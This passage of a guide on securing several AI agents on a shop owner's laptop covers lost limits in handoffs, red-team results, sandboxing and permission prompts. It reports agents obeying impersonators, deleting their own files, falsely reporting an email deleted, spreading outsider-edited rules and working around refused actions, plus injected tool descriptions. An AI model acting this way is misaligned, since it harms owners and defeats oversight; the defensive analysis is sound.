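The researchers designed these handoffs to make the limit hard to preserve, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary agents lose a limit. They had also told the last model to trust the handoff and not to let a mere caution stop it. When they replayed 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and told the model to check for authorisation, forbidden choices fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. The added instruction didn't repair the handoffs, so an agent that later read one without that instruction could still make a forbidden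 choice.

The wording of the limit also mattered. Adding an explicit instruction to stop to damaged handoffs reduced forbidden choices from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the unmet condition reduced them to 73.4%. "Do not delete" would therefore probably protect the drafts better than "the owner has not approved deletion".

Summaries tend to lose restrictions before they lose facts. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) scored how well summaries kept restrictions such as "for the scheduler only", from 0 (all lost) to 1 (all kept word for word). The score was about 0.80 without a length limit and 0.57 with a 25-word limit, while almost all the facts survived in both cases. Vague restrictions such as "use discretion" led to leaks in 38% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, while explicit restrictions led to leaks in under 15%. The three models tested date from 2025,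 so newer ones may do better.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models build AI agents, provides a figure from a less artificial setting. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), a parent agent had a detail that its sub-agents needed but never passed it on, despite instructions to include relevant context. The true share is probably higher, because the count covered only the names of data fields and left out details that arrived after the sub-agent had written its code.

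### Messages, sub-agents and shared notes

How far a receiver can judge a request's authority depends on how the request arrives.

A direct message comes from another running agent, for example over Google's Agent-to-Agent Protocol. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes this protocol as a standard for agents to communicate and collaborate. If the connection requires proof of identity, the receiver can check who sent the message. It then has to find out what the owner allowed that sender to request. The desktop client can't give the coding assistant permission to delete drafts, because the client never had that permission.

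A sub-agent gets its task from the parent agent that started it. The host application can identify that parent, so the sender's identity is rarely in doubt. But the sub-agent receives the owner's limits only if the parent or the host passes them on. The host could automatically attach the owner's original request to every sub-task, which would also let the sub-agent detect when the parent's instructions go beyond that request.

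A note in a shared folder is the least reliable of the three. Any agent that can write to the folder could have left it, and the text could have come from a web page that the browser assistant saved. The words "from the desktop client" at the top don't prove who wrote it, and neither does the file's recorded owner, since all the agents run under the computer owner's account. The receiver can use the note as information, but it should confirm with the computer's owner before deleting, sending or paying anything because of it.

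*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying what company agents may do, includes a rule that suits all three forms. An agent that delegates a task may pass on less authority than it has, but never more.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Whom an agent obeys is a central question in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers set up six agents with OpenClaw, a program that connects a language model to messaging, stored memory and a command line. Each agent had its own virtual machine at a hosting company. The agents used ProtonMail for email and talked to people and each other on Discord, a chat service. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. All had an unrestricted command line and could rewrite their own instruction files.

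For two weeks in early 2026, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents fail. The paper presents eleven main case studies and five attempts that mostly failed. One of the eleven took place after the two weeks. The case studies include leaks of private data, impersonation of an owner, background programs with no end condition, an overloaded mail server and a false accusation that an agent emailed to its contacts. Another of the eleven is a success, in which an agent helped another learn to download research papers.

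#### Obeying people who were not the owner

The agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners, as long as the request didn't look harmful. An agent called Ash gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Nothing checked whether he had a right to see them. The agents' instructions named an owner, but there was no reliable way to link that name to a verified person.

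When a researcher copied the owner's display name in a channel they had already used, Ash noticed that the permanent Discord user ID was different. But in a new private channel, Ash accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and let the researcher reassign administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions so that it can check the ID in every channel. This would help on Discord, but every other service would need its own check.

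#### Passing on unsafe practices

Ash had also saved a link to a set of rules that an outsider could edit. After the outsider changed them, Ash removed people from the chat server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, unprompted. Nothing checked who could edit the rules, and a fixed copy approved by the owner would have kept the outsider's changes from reaching Ash. The account doesn't describe Jarvis acting on the rules, so there is no evidence that the bad behaviour spread along with the link.

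Communication between agents sometimes helped. An agent called Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, then warned another agent, Mira, which had agreed to the same request. Both settled on a more cautious policy. But agreement between two agents can be weak evidence that they are right. When an email claimed that an impostor had taken over their owner's Discord account, Doug and Mira both rejected the claim. They were correct, but they had checked by asking the same account that had allegedly been taken over.

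#### Reporting work that wasn't done

In another case, a researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a made-up password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner could still see the message on ProtonMail's website, and he had to set up Ash's email again. In their discussion, Shapira and colleagues describe this as deleting the owner's entire mail server, which is more than their own record of the case shows.

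#### What the study cannot show

A single case is enough to show that a failure is possible, but the study can't show how often agents fail in these ways, and Shapira and colleagues didn't intend it to. They didn't document every unsuccessful attempt, and several researchers tried impersonation before one found a way that worked. The 69% obtained by dividing eleven case studies by sixteen is therefore not a failure rate.

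The shop owner's agents probably have more restrictions than these six and fewer people trying to break them. But a failure on her laptop could do more damage. The researchers kept their agents on separate machines partly because OpenClaw on a personal computer can access all local files and logins by default.

### What a signature establishes

A reliable identity check would have stopped the researcher who impersonated Ash's owner. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a set of such checks:

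1. *Credentials.* Each agent has a secret key for signing and a public key that others use to check its signatures. A trusted issuer signs a credential stating what the agent may do, for one task and a short time.
2. *Connections.* Both agents prove their identity before they exchange any messages. An ordinary secure web connection usually verifies only the server.
3. *Messages.* The sender signs the message itself. If another agent alters it while passing it on, the signature no longer matches.

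Suppose the desktop client drops the owner's limit from a request, then signs "Clean up the folder." The signature is valid, so the coding assistant can be confident that the client sent exactly those words, but the owner didn't authorise the request without the limit. Budzyn and colleagues similarly point out that a secure connection doesn't guarantee that a delegated task matches the authorised one.

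A credential could prevent the deletion if it let the client request moves but not deletions, and if the coding assistant's host enforced that limit. Someone would have to translate the owner's sentence into the limit correctly. Alternatively, the host could have the owner approve and sign the original request, and the client could attach the signed request to the message.

A signed report can still be false. Budzyn and colleagues propose adding zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove that a message meets certain rules without revealing its contents. They acknowledge that an invented or malicious result still passes if it fits the rules. A report listing 25 moved files could have a valid signature and a valid proof even if none of the files had moved.

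This design is for large networks and uses a register of identities on a blockchain. Budzyn and colleagues don't test it as a whole. On the shop owner's laptop, secret keys would have the same weakness as authentication tokens, because a coding assistant that could read the client's key could sign messages as the client.

### A handoff form

The owner can get much of the benefit from a short form that the sending agent has to fill in. This is how it could look for the drafts:

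| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | The owner's words: "Tidy the old drafts, but ask before deleting." |
| Permitted objects | The 25 drafts on the attached list, which the agent may move into a subfolder called "Old drafts" |
| Forbidden acts | Do not delete, overwrite or edit any file. Only the owner can lift this. If a file seems useless, leave it and ask her. |
| Source | The task comes from the owner's message at 9:40. The client chose the 25 files by their names, and she has not confirmed the list. |
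| Expiry | 6 p.m. today, or earlier if the task is finished. Do not pass the task on. |
| Proof of completion | The old and new location of each draft, and the number of files before and after |

The third row lists the four things that Sun and colleagues restored in damaged handoffs: the stop, the condition for lifting it, who can lift it, and what to do in the meantime. With all four restored, the receiving model recognised the limit in 99.2% of trials and never chose the forbidden action.

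*Agentic Behavior Engineering* also has senders separate verified facts from guesses, and sub-agents propose changes instead of making them. Each task has an identifier so the receiver can recognise a repeated request. The identifier matters little for moving drafts, but it could stop an agent from sending the same newsletter twice after a lost connection.

#### Tests of structured handoffs

Structured task requests seem to improve agents' reports more clearly than they prevent mistakes. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) had coding agents do ten small tasks from either an ordinary request or a structured one that listed permitted files, forbidden actions and required evidence. Agents listed their changed files with reasons in 93% of runs with the structured request and 7% without it. They stated known limitations in 80% of runs with it and none without it. Model reviewers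 scored the evidence at 4.73 out of 5 with the structured request and 3.90 without it.

All 64 runs passed the hidden checks and stayed within the permitted files, whichever request the agents received. The tasks were too easy to show whether structuring the request prevents errors. Structure increased token use by 13% and average running time from about 33 to 45 seconds. This overhead is small for a job that could delete files, but hardly justified when one agent asks another to look up a postcode.

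Wang and colleagues tested prevention more directly, with a field that listed who could receive each piece of information. When the field was correct, neither of their two main models leaked anything in 48 trials. When the researchers filled it in wrongly, information leaked in 44 of 48, about as often as with no restriction. The correct entries came from their answer key, which an agent on a laptop wouldn't have. The owner should therefore check the permitted objects and forbidden acts herself before an important handoff.

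### Checking the result

When the coding assistant reports back, the desktop client should check that the folder holds 40 files, with all 25 drafts in the subfolder and the 15 finished issues unchanged. A short program can do this without relying on a model's judgement, by comparing the files' names and contents with a list made before the work started. Counting the files isn't enough, because an agent could delete one and create another.

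The client also has to check in the right place. Ash's local email setup was gone, but the message remained in the mailbox on ProtonMail's server. After a price change, the client should open the shop's public page as well as the price list, in case the website still shows the old price.

*Do Not Restart* (2026) describes a program for agents taking over half-finished tasks. It checks proposed changes before the first one reaches live data, then uses records of the actual changes to confirm completion. The program rejected 43 proposals and put another 81 cases on hold before any live change. Its weak point was the list of required changes, which an audit found was missing six of the 68. Later checks caught four of the omissions, but the other two led to false confirmations that the work was complete.

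The owner's form could fail in the same way. If the client listed only 20 of the 25 drafts on it, the coding assistant could move those 20, pass every check and leave five behind. The client should therefore also compare the finished folder with the owner's original sentence.

An agent can do a task correctly and still report it inaccurately. One of Schmalbach's agents repaired the fault it was given but claimed to have fixed four failing tests when only two had been failing. Two of the three reviewers noticed the error. If the client can't check a claim, it should tell the owner that the other agent reported the job done and that nobody has verified it.

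## Confining each agent to what its task needs

A handoff form can include an instruction not to delete the shop owner's drafts, but the coding assistant can still delete them from its command line. Isolation removes that ability by having the operating system limit which files, network connections and devices the agent can use. These limits apply even if the agent misreads a request or follows instructions in a stranger's text.

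### Five levels of separation

The table shows what usually stays shared between an agent and the rest of the laptop at each level.

| Level | Files | Network | Screen and clipboard | Logins | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits inside the application | Everything her account can open, if a command gets past the checks | Shared | Shared | Shared | Little setup, no extra memory |
| Restricted process | Folders in the policy, plus some system and developer folders | Shared unless the policy limits it | Same desktop, though a policy may restrict its use | Those the policy passes on | Some commands fail until she adds permissions |
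| Separate account and desktop session | Public folders, and any she grants | Usually shared, including local services | Separate | Its own | Memory for a second session, and new logins |
| Virtual machine | Folders she shares with it | Its own, often with a route to the home network | Separate, unless she links the clipboard | Its own | Often gigabytes of memory, and a second set of programs |
| Remote computer | Files she uploads or connects | The provider's | Separate, unless a desktop client links back | Accounts she connects | Fees, and her files leave the laptop |

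GitHub's *Allowing tools* gives an example of the first level, in which Copilot may run any Git command except the one that pushes changes to a remote copy. Such rules check only the text of a command. If the owner allows the command that runs the website's tests, and a test script deletes a folder, the rule won't prevent the deletion. A restricted process would prevent it if the policy didn't allow changes to that folder. Separate working copies of a project aren't a level of isolation, because a command run in one copy can still open any other file.

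A remote computer can be cheap to rent. At the prices GitHub gave in June 2026 for Copilot's cloud sessions, an hour with 4 GiB of memory costs about 13 cents, so 40 hours a month would cost a little over five dollars. The larger drawback is that an agent can do less there, because a rented Linux machine has none of the owner's Windows programs and only the files she sends it.

### Agent Workspace and agent accounts

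Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes agent workspace, an experimental feature that gave Windows its first version of the third level. An agent gets its own Windows account and works in a separate session with its own desktop, while the owner continues in hers. Only an administrator can turn the feature on, and doing so enables it for everyone who uses the computer.

An agent account has limited access to the owner's personal folders. At first, turning the feature on gave agents access to six of them: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. A December 2025 preview let the owner choose, for each agent, whether to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it. This setting seems to cover all six folders together, which is too coarse for someone who keeps invoices and contracts in Documents. The agent can also open any folder that all signed-in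 users can open, and use any program installed for everyone.

The preview had awkward side effects. Windows wouldn't sleep during an active conversation with Copilot, and at shutdown it could warn the owner that someone else was still using the PC.

Microsoft also created the Windows on-device registry, a list of tool servers that agents on the computer can find and use. It calls these servers agent connectors. By default, registered connectors run inside the agent workspace, and Windows asks the owner before letting an agent use them. Microsoft's *The secure, open platform for AI and agents* adds that connectors have their own identity and audit trail. However, a host can start a tool server from its own settings file, without the registry. The list of connectors in Windows may therefore not be complete, and the owner should still do the search described earlier.

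### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) apply this approach at several levels of isolation. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced them in June to extend security beyond the application and the model into the operating system. They became generally available on 7 October, according to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026).

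An application's developer writes a policy file in JSON, a common text format for settings. The file specifies which folders the contained program may read or change, which network connections it may make, and how far it may use the graphical interface. MXC translates the policy into whatever controls the chosen container supports. As Clubic explains, an agent could then edit a website's files but couldn't open the user's personal documents or change its own rights.

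| Container | What it separates | Suitable work | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process container | Files and network access of a program | Running code the model has just written | Windows 11, macOS, Linux |
| Session container | Also the account, desktop and clipboard | Long tasks and programs with windows | Windows 11 |
| WSL container | A Linux environment within Windows | Development with Linux tools | Windows 11 |
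| MicroVM | A small virtual machine | The riskiest operations | Experimental |

The session container is the one most like agent workspace. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* reported that in the June preview it supported only sessions without an interactive desktop. According to Clubic, the October version lets agents use applications. The WSL container could help with the problem, discussed earlier, of agents hidden inside Linux on Windows, because Microsoft (2026) has updated Defender's WSL plug-in to monitor events in WSL containers too.

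#### Enforcement, learning and permissive modes

A new policy often omits something the agent needs. MXC has three modes to help developers find the omissions:

- *Enforcement* blocks whatever the policy doesn't allow.
- *Learning* blocks the same operations and records each refused attempt in a report.
- *Permissive* lets the operations through and records them. Other Windows protections still apply.

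Suppose a developer wants to confine an agent that builds the shop's website. In permissive mode, the agent finishes the build, and the report lists every folder and address the policy would have refused. In learning mode, the build may stop at the first refusal, so the report can miss folders and addresses the agent would have needed later. But MXC provides no protection in permissive mode, so the developer should use it on a copy of the project with no real logins.

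The developer should also approve an entry on the list only if the task needs it. If a page steers the agent into opening the contracts folder during the trial, that folder will appear on the list as if the agent needed it. These reports are available only for process containers on Windows.

#### Which agents it covers

MXC protects an agent only if the agent's maker has built in support for it. At release, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw supported it, while Claude Code and Perplexity were due to follow. Even in a product that supports it, MXC confines only the work that the product sends to a container.

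System requirements vary too. According to IlSoftware.it, process containers run on updated copies of Windows 11 from version 24H2 onward. But GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* lists version 25H2 with a particular update as the minimum for Copilot's sandbox. The owner's computer may therefore meet MXC's requirements and still be unable to run her agent's sandbox.

Two features for companies were still missing in October: rules set through Intune (Microsoft's device management service) and an identity system that distinguishes an agent's actions from an employee's. GitHub already lets companies restrict Copilot through its own managed settings.

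### What the system enforces and what the application checks

When Copilot's local sandbox entered public preview in June, GitHub (2026) described it as covering shell commands. By November, it also covered local tool servers and language servers, which are programs that analyse code for an editor. The sandbox still does not cover actions that Copilot performs inside its own process.

Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* describes this boundary for its code editor, Visual Studio Code, and GitHub's settings page adds details for the command-line version of Copilot.

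| Action | What limits it |
|---|---|
| A shell command and the programs it starts | The operating system |
| A local tool server or language server | The operating system, if the relevant setting is on |
| The editor's built-in tools for reading and editing files | The application's permission checks |
| Built-in web requests and connections to remote tool servers | The application's network settings |
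| What a remote tool server does with a request | The remote service |

In the editor, an agent that can't open the contracts folder from its command line may therefore still be able to open it with the built-in reading tool. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* notes that the approval prompt for sensitive files covers only supported edits. The prompt doesn't restrict reading, and some automatic modes can skip it.

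#### Permissive defaults in Copilot

According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, a sandboxed command can write to the current folder, the project's Git records, temporary folders and some caches. The rest of the owner's home folder is mostly out of reach. By default, commands can also make outbound internet connections and read the settings of developer tools, including login tokens that package managers store there. A command that an agent runs because of text on a web page could read such a token and send it away without leaving the sandbox. The owner can prevent this by switching off developer-tool access or limiting the permitted addresses.

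Copilot handles Git and GitHub logins better by giving the command a placeholder instead of the real credential. A local proxy, a program that relays the command's web requests, inserts the real credential only in requests to approved addresses. The owner can mask other keys in the same way. A steered command can't steal a masked key because it never receives it, but it can still use the key for anything the approved service allows.

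When the sandbox blocks a command, Copilot can ask to run it again with wider access. The same prompt may include an option to switch off the sandbox for the rest of the session. A command that runs fully outside the sandbox gets the real credentials, so the masking no longer protects them. The owner can forbid these requests in the settings.

#### An exception for localhost on Windows

On Windows, rules about permitted addresses work only if local network access is also on. When both network settings are on and the owner adds a rule that permits an address, Copilot automatically permits localhost too. If her version of Windows supports localhost connections, a rule meant to narrow the coding assistant's access could let it reach the stock database's tool server. She can prevent this with rules that explicitly block localhost.

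Copilot's desktop application and command-line version have separate settings. Local network access is on by default in the desktop application and off by default in the command-line version. In both, a command fails rather than running unprotected if Windows can't enforce a block on a folder, which is inconvenient but safe.

### The macOS and Linux equivalents

On macOS, MXC's process container uses Seatbelt, the system's built-in mechanism for restricting programs. On Linux, it uses Bubblewrap, which starts a program with a limited view of the computer's files. Origin reported in June that Codex also used Seatbelt on macOS, but on Linux it used two kernel features, Landlock and seccomp. Landlock restricts access to files, and seccomp restricts the requests a program can make to the kernel.

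The same policy can have different effects on different operating systems. With Copilot's local network access off, a sandboxed command on macOS can't connect even to a test website it has just started. On Linux, the command can connect to that website because sandboxed commands have their own private network, but it can't connect directly to services elsewhere on the laptop. On macOS, Copilot also blocks commands from accessing the keychain, where the system stores passwords, unless the user changes a settings file.

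Session containers exist only on Windows. On the other two systems, the owner can create an ordinary second account and switch to it, but this is less convenient and includes no special support for agents.

### AgentBound and limits for tool servers

A general sandbox gives all the tool servers in a session much the same limits, although a weather server and a file server need very different access. Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound to confine each server separately, using the resource declarations mentioned earlier.

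#### How a server gets its permissions

To choose a vocabulary for the declarations, they collected 16 uses of agents from 11 papers and matched the agents' actions to Android's app permissions. They then compared the result with macOS's permission system, removed permissions that make sense only on phones, and added desktop ones such as running commands. The final list includes reading files, making network connections and capturing the screen.

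A server gets its permissions in three steps:

1. A model reads the server's code and documentation and drafts a list of needed capabilities, with a reason for each. It does this five times, and a second model merges the drafts. The server's developer should then review the list.
2. When the server starts, the user turns each general capability into a specific permission. "Read files" becomes one folder, and "use the network" becomes particular addresses.
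3. AgentBound runs the server in a Docker container that contains only those folders and secrets and can connect only to those addresses. A request for something outside the list stops the server.

The server's own code doesn't have to change.

#### How accurate the lists were

Bühler and colleagues generated lists for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of the lists to the servers' developers. About three quarters of the developers never replied, 17 accepted the list, four rejected it, and another four were still discussing it. The headline accuracy of 80.9% is the share who accepted among the 21 developers who made a decision. So small a sample is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 95%.

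They also wrote lists by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. Of 816 yes-or-no decisions, 17 for each server, 787 (96.4%) matched. The generated lists suggest that a typical server needs only about three of the 17 capabilities, so even an empty list would match on about 80% of decisions. The number of lists that matched completely, 28 of 48, is therefore more informative.

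The model erred mostly on the safe side. It omitted a needed capability 23 times, which makes a server fail until someone corrects the list, and added an unneeded one six times, which gives the server access it shouldn't have. Neither accuracy figure covers the second step, in which a user can still choose the wrong folder.

#### What it blocked

In a first test, a server tried to steal a secret key file. It succeeded when it ran without a container. With only the network blocked, it could read the file but not send it. With file access restricted too, it couldn't read the file.

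The researchers then tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped eight, including servers that tried to contact an unapproved address or open files outside their permissions, and a ninth only for some of its methods. The other five stayed within their permissions or never used the computer's resources. For example, a time server's tool description included an instruction for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different, legitimate server. The container would not block these transfers because the legitimate server had permission to make them.

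AgentBound has two smaller gaps. It installs a server's software before restricting the network, so a malicious installation script could connect anywhere from inside the container. It also translates approved site names into network addresses. If an approved site shares its address with others, as sites on large content networks do, the server could probably reach those too.

#### How much it slowed the servers

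Starting a server took about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds longer in a container. After that, each operation took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on macOS and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux, so the total delay over a thousand operations would be less than a second. These measurements don't include memory use or the time the owner would spend installing Docker and answering a set of permission questions for each server. The tests didn't cover Windows.

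### Claude Cowork works remotely but reaches the laptop

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, used to run in a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer, as Origin described in June. Since 6 October 2026, new tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run on Anthropic's servers instead. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* describes how the work is now divided.

| Work | Where it happens | What limits it |
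|---|---|---|
| Running code | A temporary environment on Anthropic's servers | It can't reach the user's home network and disappears after the session |
| Opening and changing local files | The laptop, through Claude Desktop | Folders the user has connected, and permission checks |
| Using websites | A browser on the laptop | Browser safeguards and the chosen approval mode |
| Controlling the screen | The laptop | Permission for each application, but no sandbox |
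| Running local tool servers | The laptop | The rights of the user's account |

The temporary environment protects the laptop from faulty code, but four of the five kinds of work still reach the laptop. Anthropic warns that isolation limits where the code runs, not what Claude can read or do. If the shop owner connects her invoices folder, Cowork, running in a data centre, can change her invoices much as a local agent could.

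Screen control is the largest gap in Cowork's confinement. It isn't restricted to connected folders, and Cowork doesn't have to ask before using it to delete a file permanently. If the owner lets Cowork use her file manager, it can delete contracts from a folder she never connected. Similarly, Cowork's network limits don't cover web search, web fetching or tool servers, including the browser extension.

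Working in a cloud session instead of a local virtual machine can also send more of her data off the laptop. The provider's servers receive whatever text the model has to read in either case, but with a local virtual machine, a program could sort a large customer file on the laptop and send the model only the totals. In a cloud session, Anthropic's servers process the local files that Claude opens.

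Closing Claude Desktop stops cloud sessions from reaching the laptop. Scheduled tasks still run and can still use connected online accounts and files saved to the Claude account.

### A policy for the three-agent laptop

The owner can now use her table of what each agent can reach to set limits on each one. Suppose the browser assistant collects product sheets from suppliers, the desktop client updates invoices and prices, and the coding assistant (Copilot's command-line version) maintains the website. She creates a folder called Incoming for the product sheets and one called Prices for the price list.

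| Agent | Isolation | Files | Network and logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser assistant | A second Windows account with its own browser | Writes to Incoming, and can't open her personal folders | Any website, but logged in only to the shop's administration page |
| Desktop client | The client's own folder limits, with screen control off | Reads Incoming, and changes Invoices and Prices | Web and email tools off |
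| Coding assistant | A restricted process | Changes the website's folder and reads Prices | Only the payment company's documentation and the package registry |

The desktop client's limits are the weakest because they depend on its own checks. If its maker adds support for session containers, she should move the client into one. Until then, she could run it under a third account, though she would have to switch accounts whenever she needs it.

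For the coding assistant, she switches off developer-tool access, GitHub credentials and requests to leave the sandbox. She adds Prices as a read-only folder, and makes instruction and settings files inside the website's folder read-only too. The network part of her Copilot settings file could look like this:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "userPolicy": {
      "network": {
        "allowedHosts": ["docs.payments.example", "registry.npmjs.org"],
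        "blockedHosts": ["localhost", "127.0.0.1", "::1"]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

On Windows, she also has to switch on local network access for these rules to work. The last line then blocks commands from reaching the laptop's local services. It probably also stops the coding assistant from checking its own test website, so she has to open that site herself or allow wider access while she needs it.

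#### Testing the policy

IlSoftware.it recommends testing a sandbox on test files with one harmless task it should allow and one it should block. The owner can run this test for each agent after restarting it, because the Copilot app applies some changes only to new sessions.

| Agent | Allowed action | Forbidden action | Expected refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser assistant | Save a supplier's product sheet to Incoming | Open the account page at her bank | The bank asks for a login |
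| Desktop client | Change a price in a test copy in Prices | Create an empty file in the website's folder | The client reports that it has no access |
| Coding assistant | Create a test page in the website's folder | Read a dummy file in Contracts | Windows denies access |

The test works only if the agent attempts the forbidden action. If the model declines, the owner still doesn't know whether the barrier would have stopped it. She should look for an error from the bank, the client or Windows. She should also check the browser's saved passwords, because a login page offers little protection if the browser fills it in.

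She should run the coding assistant's forbidden test twice, once with a shell command and once with its built-in reading tool. The two may go through different checks, so one can be blocked while the other succeeds. Copilot's `/sandbox policy` command lists the folders and network access that sandboxed commands actually have, which can reveal wider permissions that individual tests would miss.

The allowed actions matter as much as the blocked ones. If the coding assistant can't create a page, the owner will be tempted to switch off the sandbox to finish her work.

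### What remains open after isolation

#### A folder two agents share

Under this policy, web text can still reach the coding assistant, now through Incoming and the price list. Read-only access stops the assistant from damaging the file, but the assistant can still be influenced by what it reads.

The owner could limit what reaches the coding assistant through the list by giving the assistant a checked copy instead. A short program would make the copy only if every entry was a known product code or a number within a set range. This check would block a sentence written to steer the agent, but not a wrong price within the range.

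#### A logged-in account

The second Windows account keeps the browser assistant away from the owner's files, email and bank, but it doesn't limit what the assistant does on the shop's administration page. An assistant steered by text in a customer's message could cut every price or cancel orders without opening a local file.

The limit has to come from the shop's software. If it offers staff accounts, she can give the assistant one that can edit product descriptions but can't issue refunds or change prices. An agent in a virtual machine or on a remote computer needs the same restriction, since its shop login works from there too.

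#### Harmful use of a granted permission

The coding assistant needs to change the website's files, so it can also break them. Giving it access to fewer folders wouldn't help, because good and bad edits affect the same files. The cryptocurrency transfer in AgentBound's tests poses the same problem. The owner could limit the damage by letting the assistant edit only a working copy, then reviewing the changes and publishing them herself.

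### Separation or shared context

Microsoft warns that the process sandbox in Visual Studio Code is neither a virtual machine nor a user-account boundary, and that nobody should use it as the only security boundary. This is one reason to separate agents more strongly. A virtual machine with no shared folders or logins has far fewer settings to get wrong, and the owner doesn't have to predict every file that a manipulated agent might look for.

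People who prefer lighter limits say that separation adds work. The maintainer of copilot_here, a program that ran Copilot in a container, stopped developing it once Copilot's own sandbox became generally available. In NuGet's *copilot_here*, he recommends the built-in sandbox to most users because it needs no container software and works with the tools already on the computer. He also prefers how it handles credentials, where the lighter option is stronger, because it masks them while his own program exposed the real GitHub token to commands.

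Agents also produce some of their most useful results by combining sources. Anthropic describes how Cowork can analyse figures in Excel and move a chart into a PowerPoint presentation, sometimes without being explicitly asked to move it. A user preparing a sales talk may welcome this, but if the workbook also contains salaries, the agent could include them in the slides shown to the audience. Both cases involve the same programs, so a setting that only controls which programs the agent can use cannot distinguish them. Someone has to decide which workbooks the agent may open.

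Much of the disagreement is about what people do when a limit gets in their way. Suppose a strict policy blocks the coding assistant five times a day, and the owner switches off the sandbox for the rest of the session after the first block. A looser policy that she left on would have protected her better. This is a reason to allow the few folders and addresses that her ordinary work needs, then forbid exceptions during a session.

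Sharing logins is harder to justify, because one bad action can do much more damage. The browser assistant reads strangers' text all day, and giving it a product sheet takes the owner less than a minute. Keeping it logged out of her bank is worth that inconvenience, even if it never tries to open the bank's page. The coding assistant can safely have more freedom in a copy of the website with no customer data, where the owner can discard a bad change and start again.

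## Approving actions, recording them and undoing them

Isolation doesn't stop an agent from misusing the access its task requires. The shop owner relies instead on approving actions before the agent takes them, or on having a record of them and a way to undo them afterwards.

### Which actions deserve a question

An agent should ask before it does something that the owner can't easily reverse or that affects other people. Four kinds of action qualify:

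- *Actions with no way back*, such as deleting the only copy of a contract.
- *Actions that leave the computer*, such as sending an email or publishing a page.
- *Spending money*, including free trials that turn into subscriptions.
- *Changing permissions*, such as adding a tool server or sharing a folder. One careless answer here can remove later questions.

Agents can take most other actions without asking. If the owner has a saved version of the price list, she can reverse a bad edit in a minute. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. It also points out that agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal. If the owner refuses to let the coding assistant delete a file, it may erase the file's contents instead, so she should also tell it which result she is ruling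 out.

### How people answer permission prompts

When agents ask permission for everything, people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

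Anthropic also had a research company give coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replace the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused six that the reviewer allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%). Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product, and the testers may have taken less care than they would with their own files.

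People outside the software industry did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant that attempted 11 necessary actions and seven that went beyond its task. Those who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. It probably helped that there were only 18 prompts and that they described each action in plain language, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. Approval also depended on the action. In this group, 88% allowed a call to the airport, 35% allowed the permanent deletion of an old timesheet, and 21% allowed a public post about the user's trip.

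Participants who set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data received fewer prompts, 10.9 on average, but didn't make better decisions. They blocked only 39.6% of the unrequested actions. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some of this group later and not at random, so the exact difference from other participants is uncertain. When the owner already knows she doesn't want something, such as the browser assistant buying anything, "never" protects her better than "ask", which only postpones the decision.

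Approving a plan may be a better use of a user's attention than approving each action. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of individual requests. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little to judge. However, some users presumably reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and an agent can depart from a plan after the user approves it.

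### How well automatic reviewers perform

Anthropic made auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, the default on several plans in August 2026. In October, it announced the same change for most of its other apps.

The best independent test so far comes from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits, such as cancelling old jobs on a computer where some of the jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 115 of them. Its results depend heavily on the test:

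| What the test contained | Who ran it | Unsafe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks inserted into coding sessions, after improvements | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | 93% |
| Clearly dangerous commands | Anthropic | 89% |
| Real cases of an agent going too far | Anthropic | 83% |
| Requests with unclear limits | Ji and colleagues | 19% |

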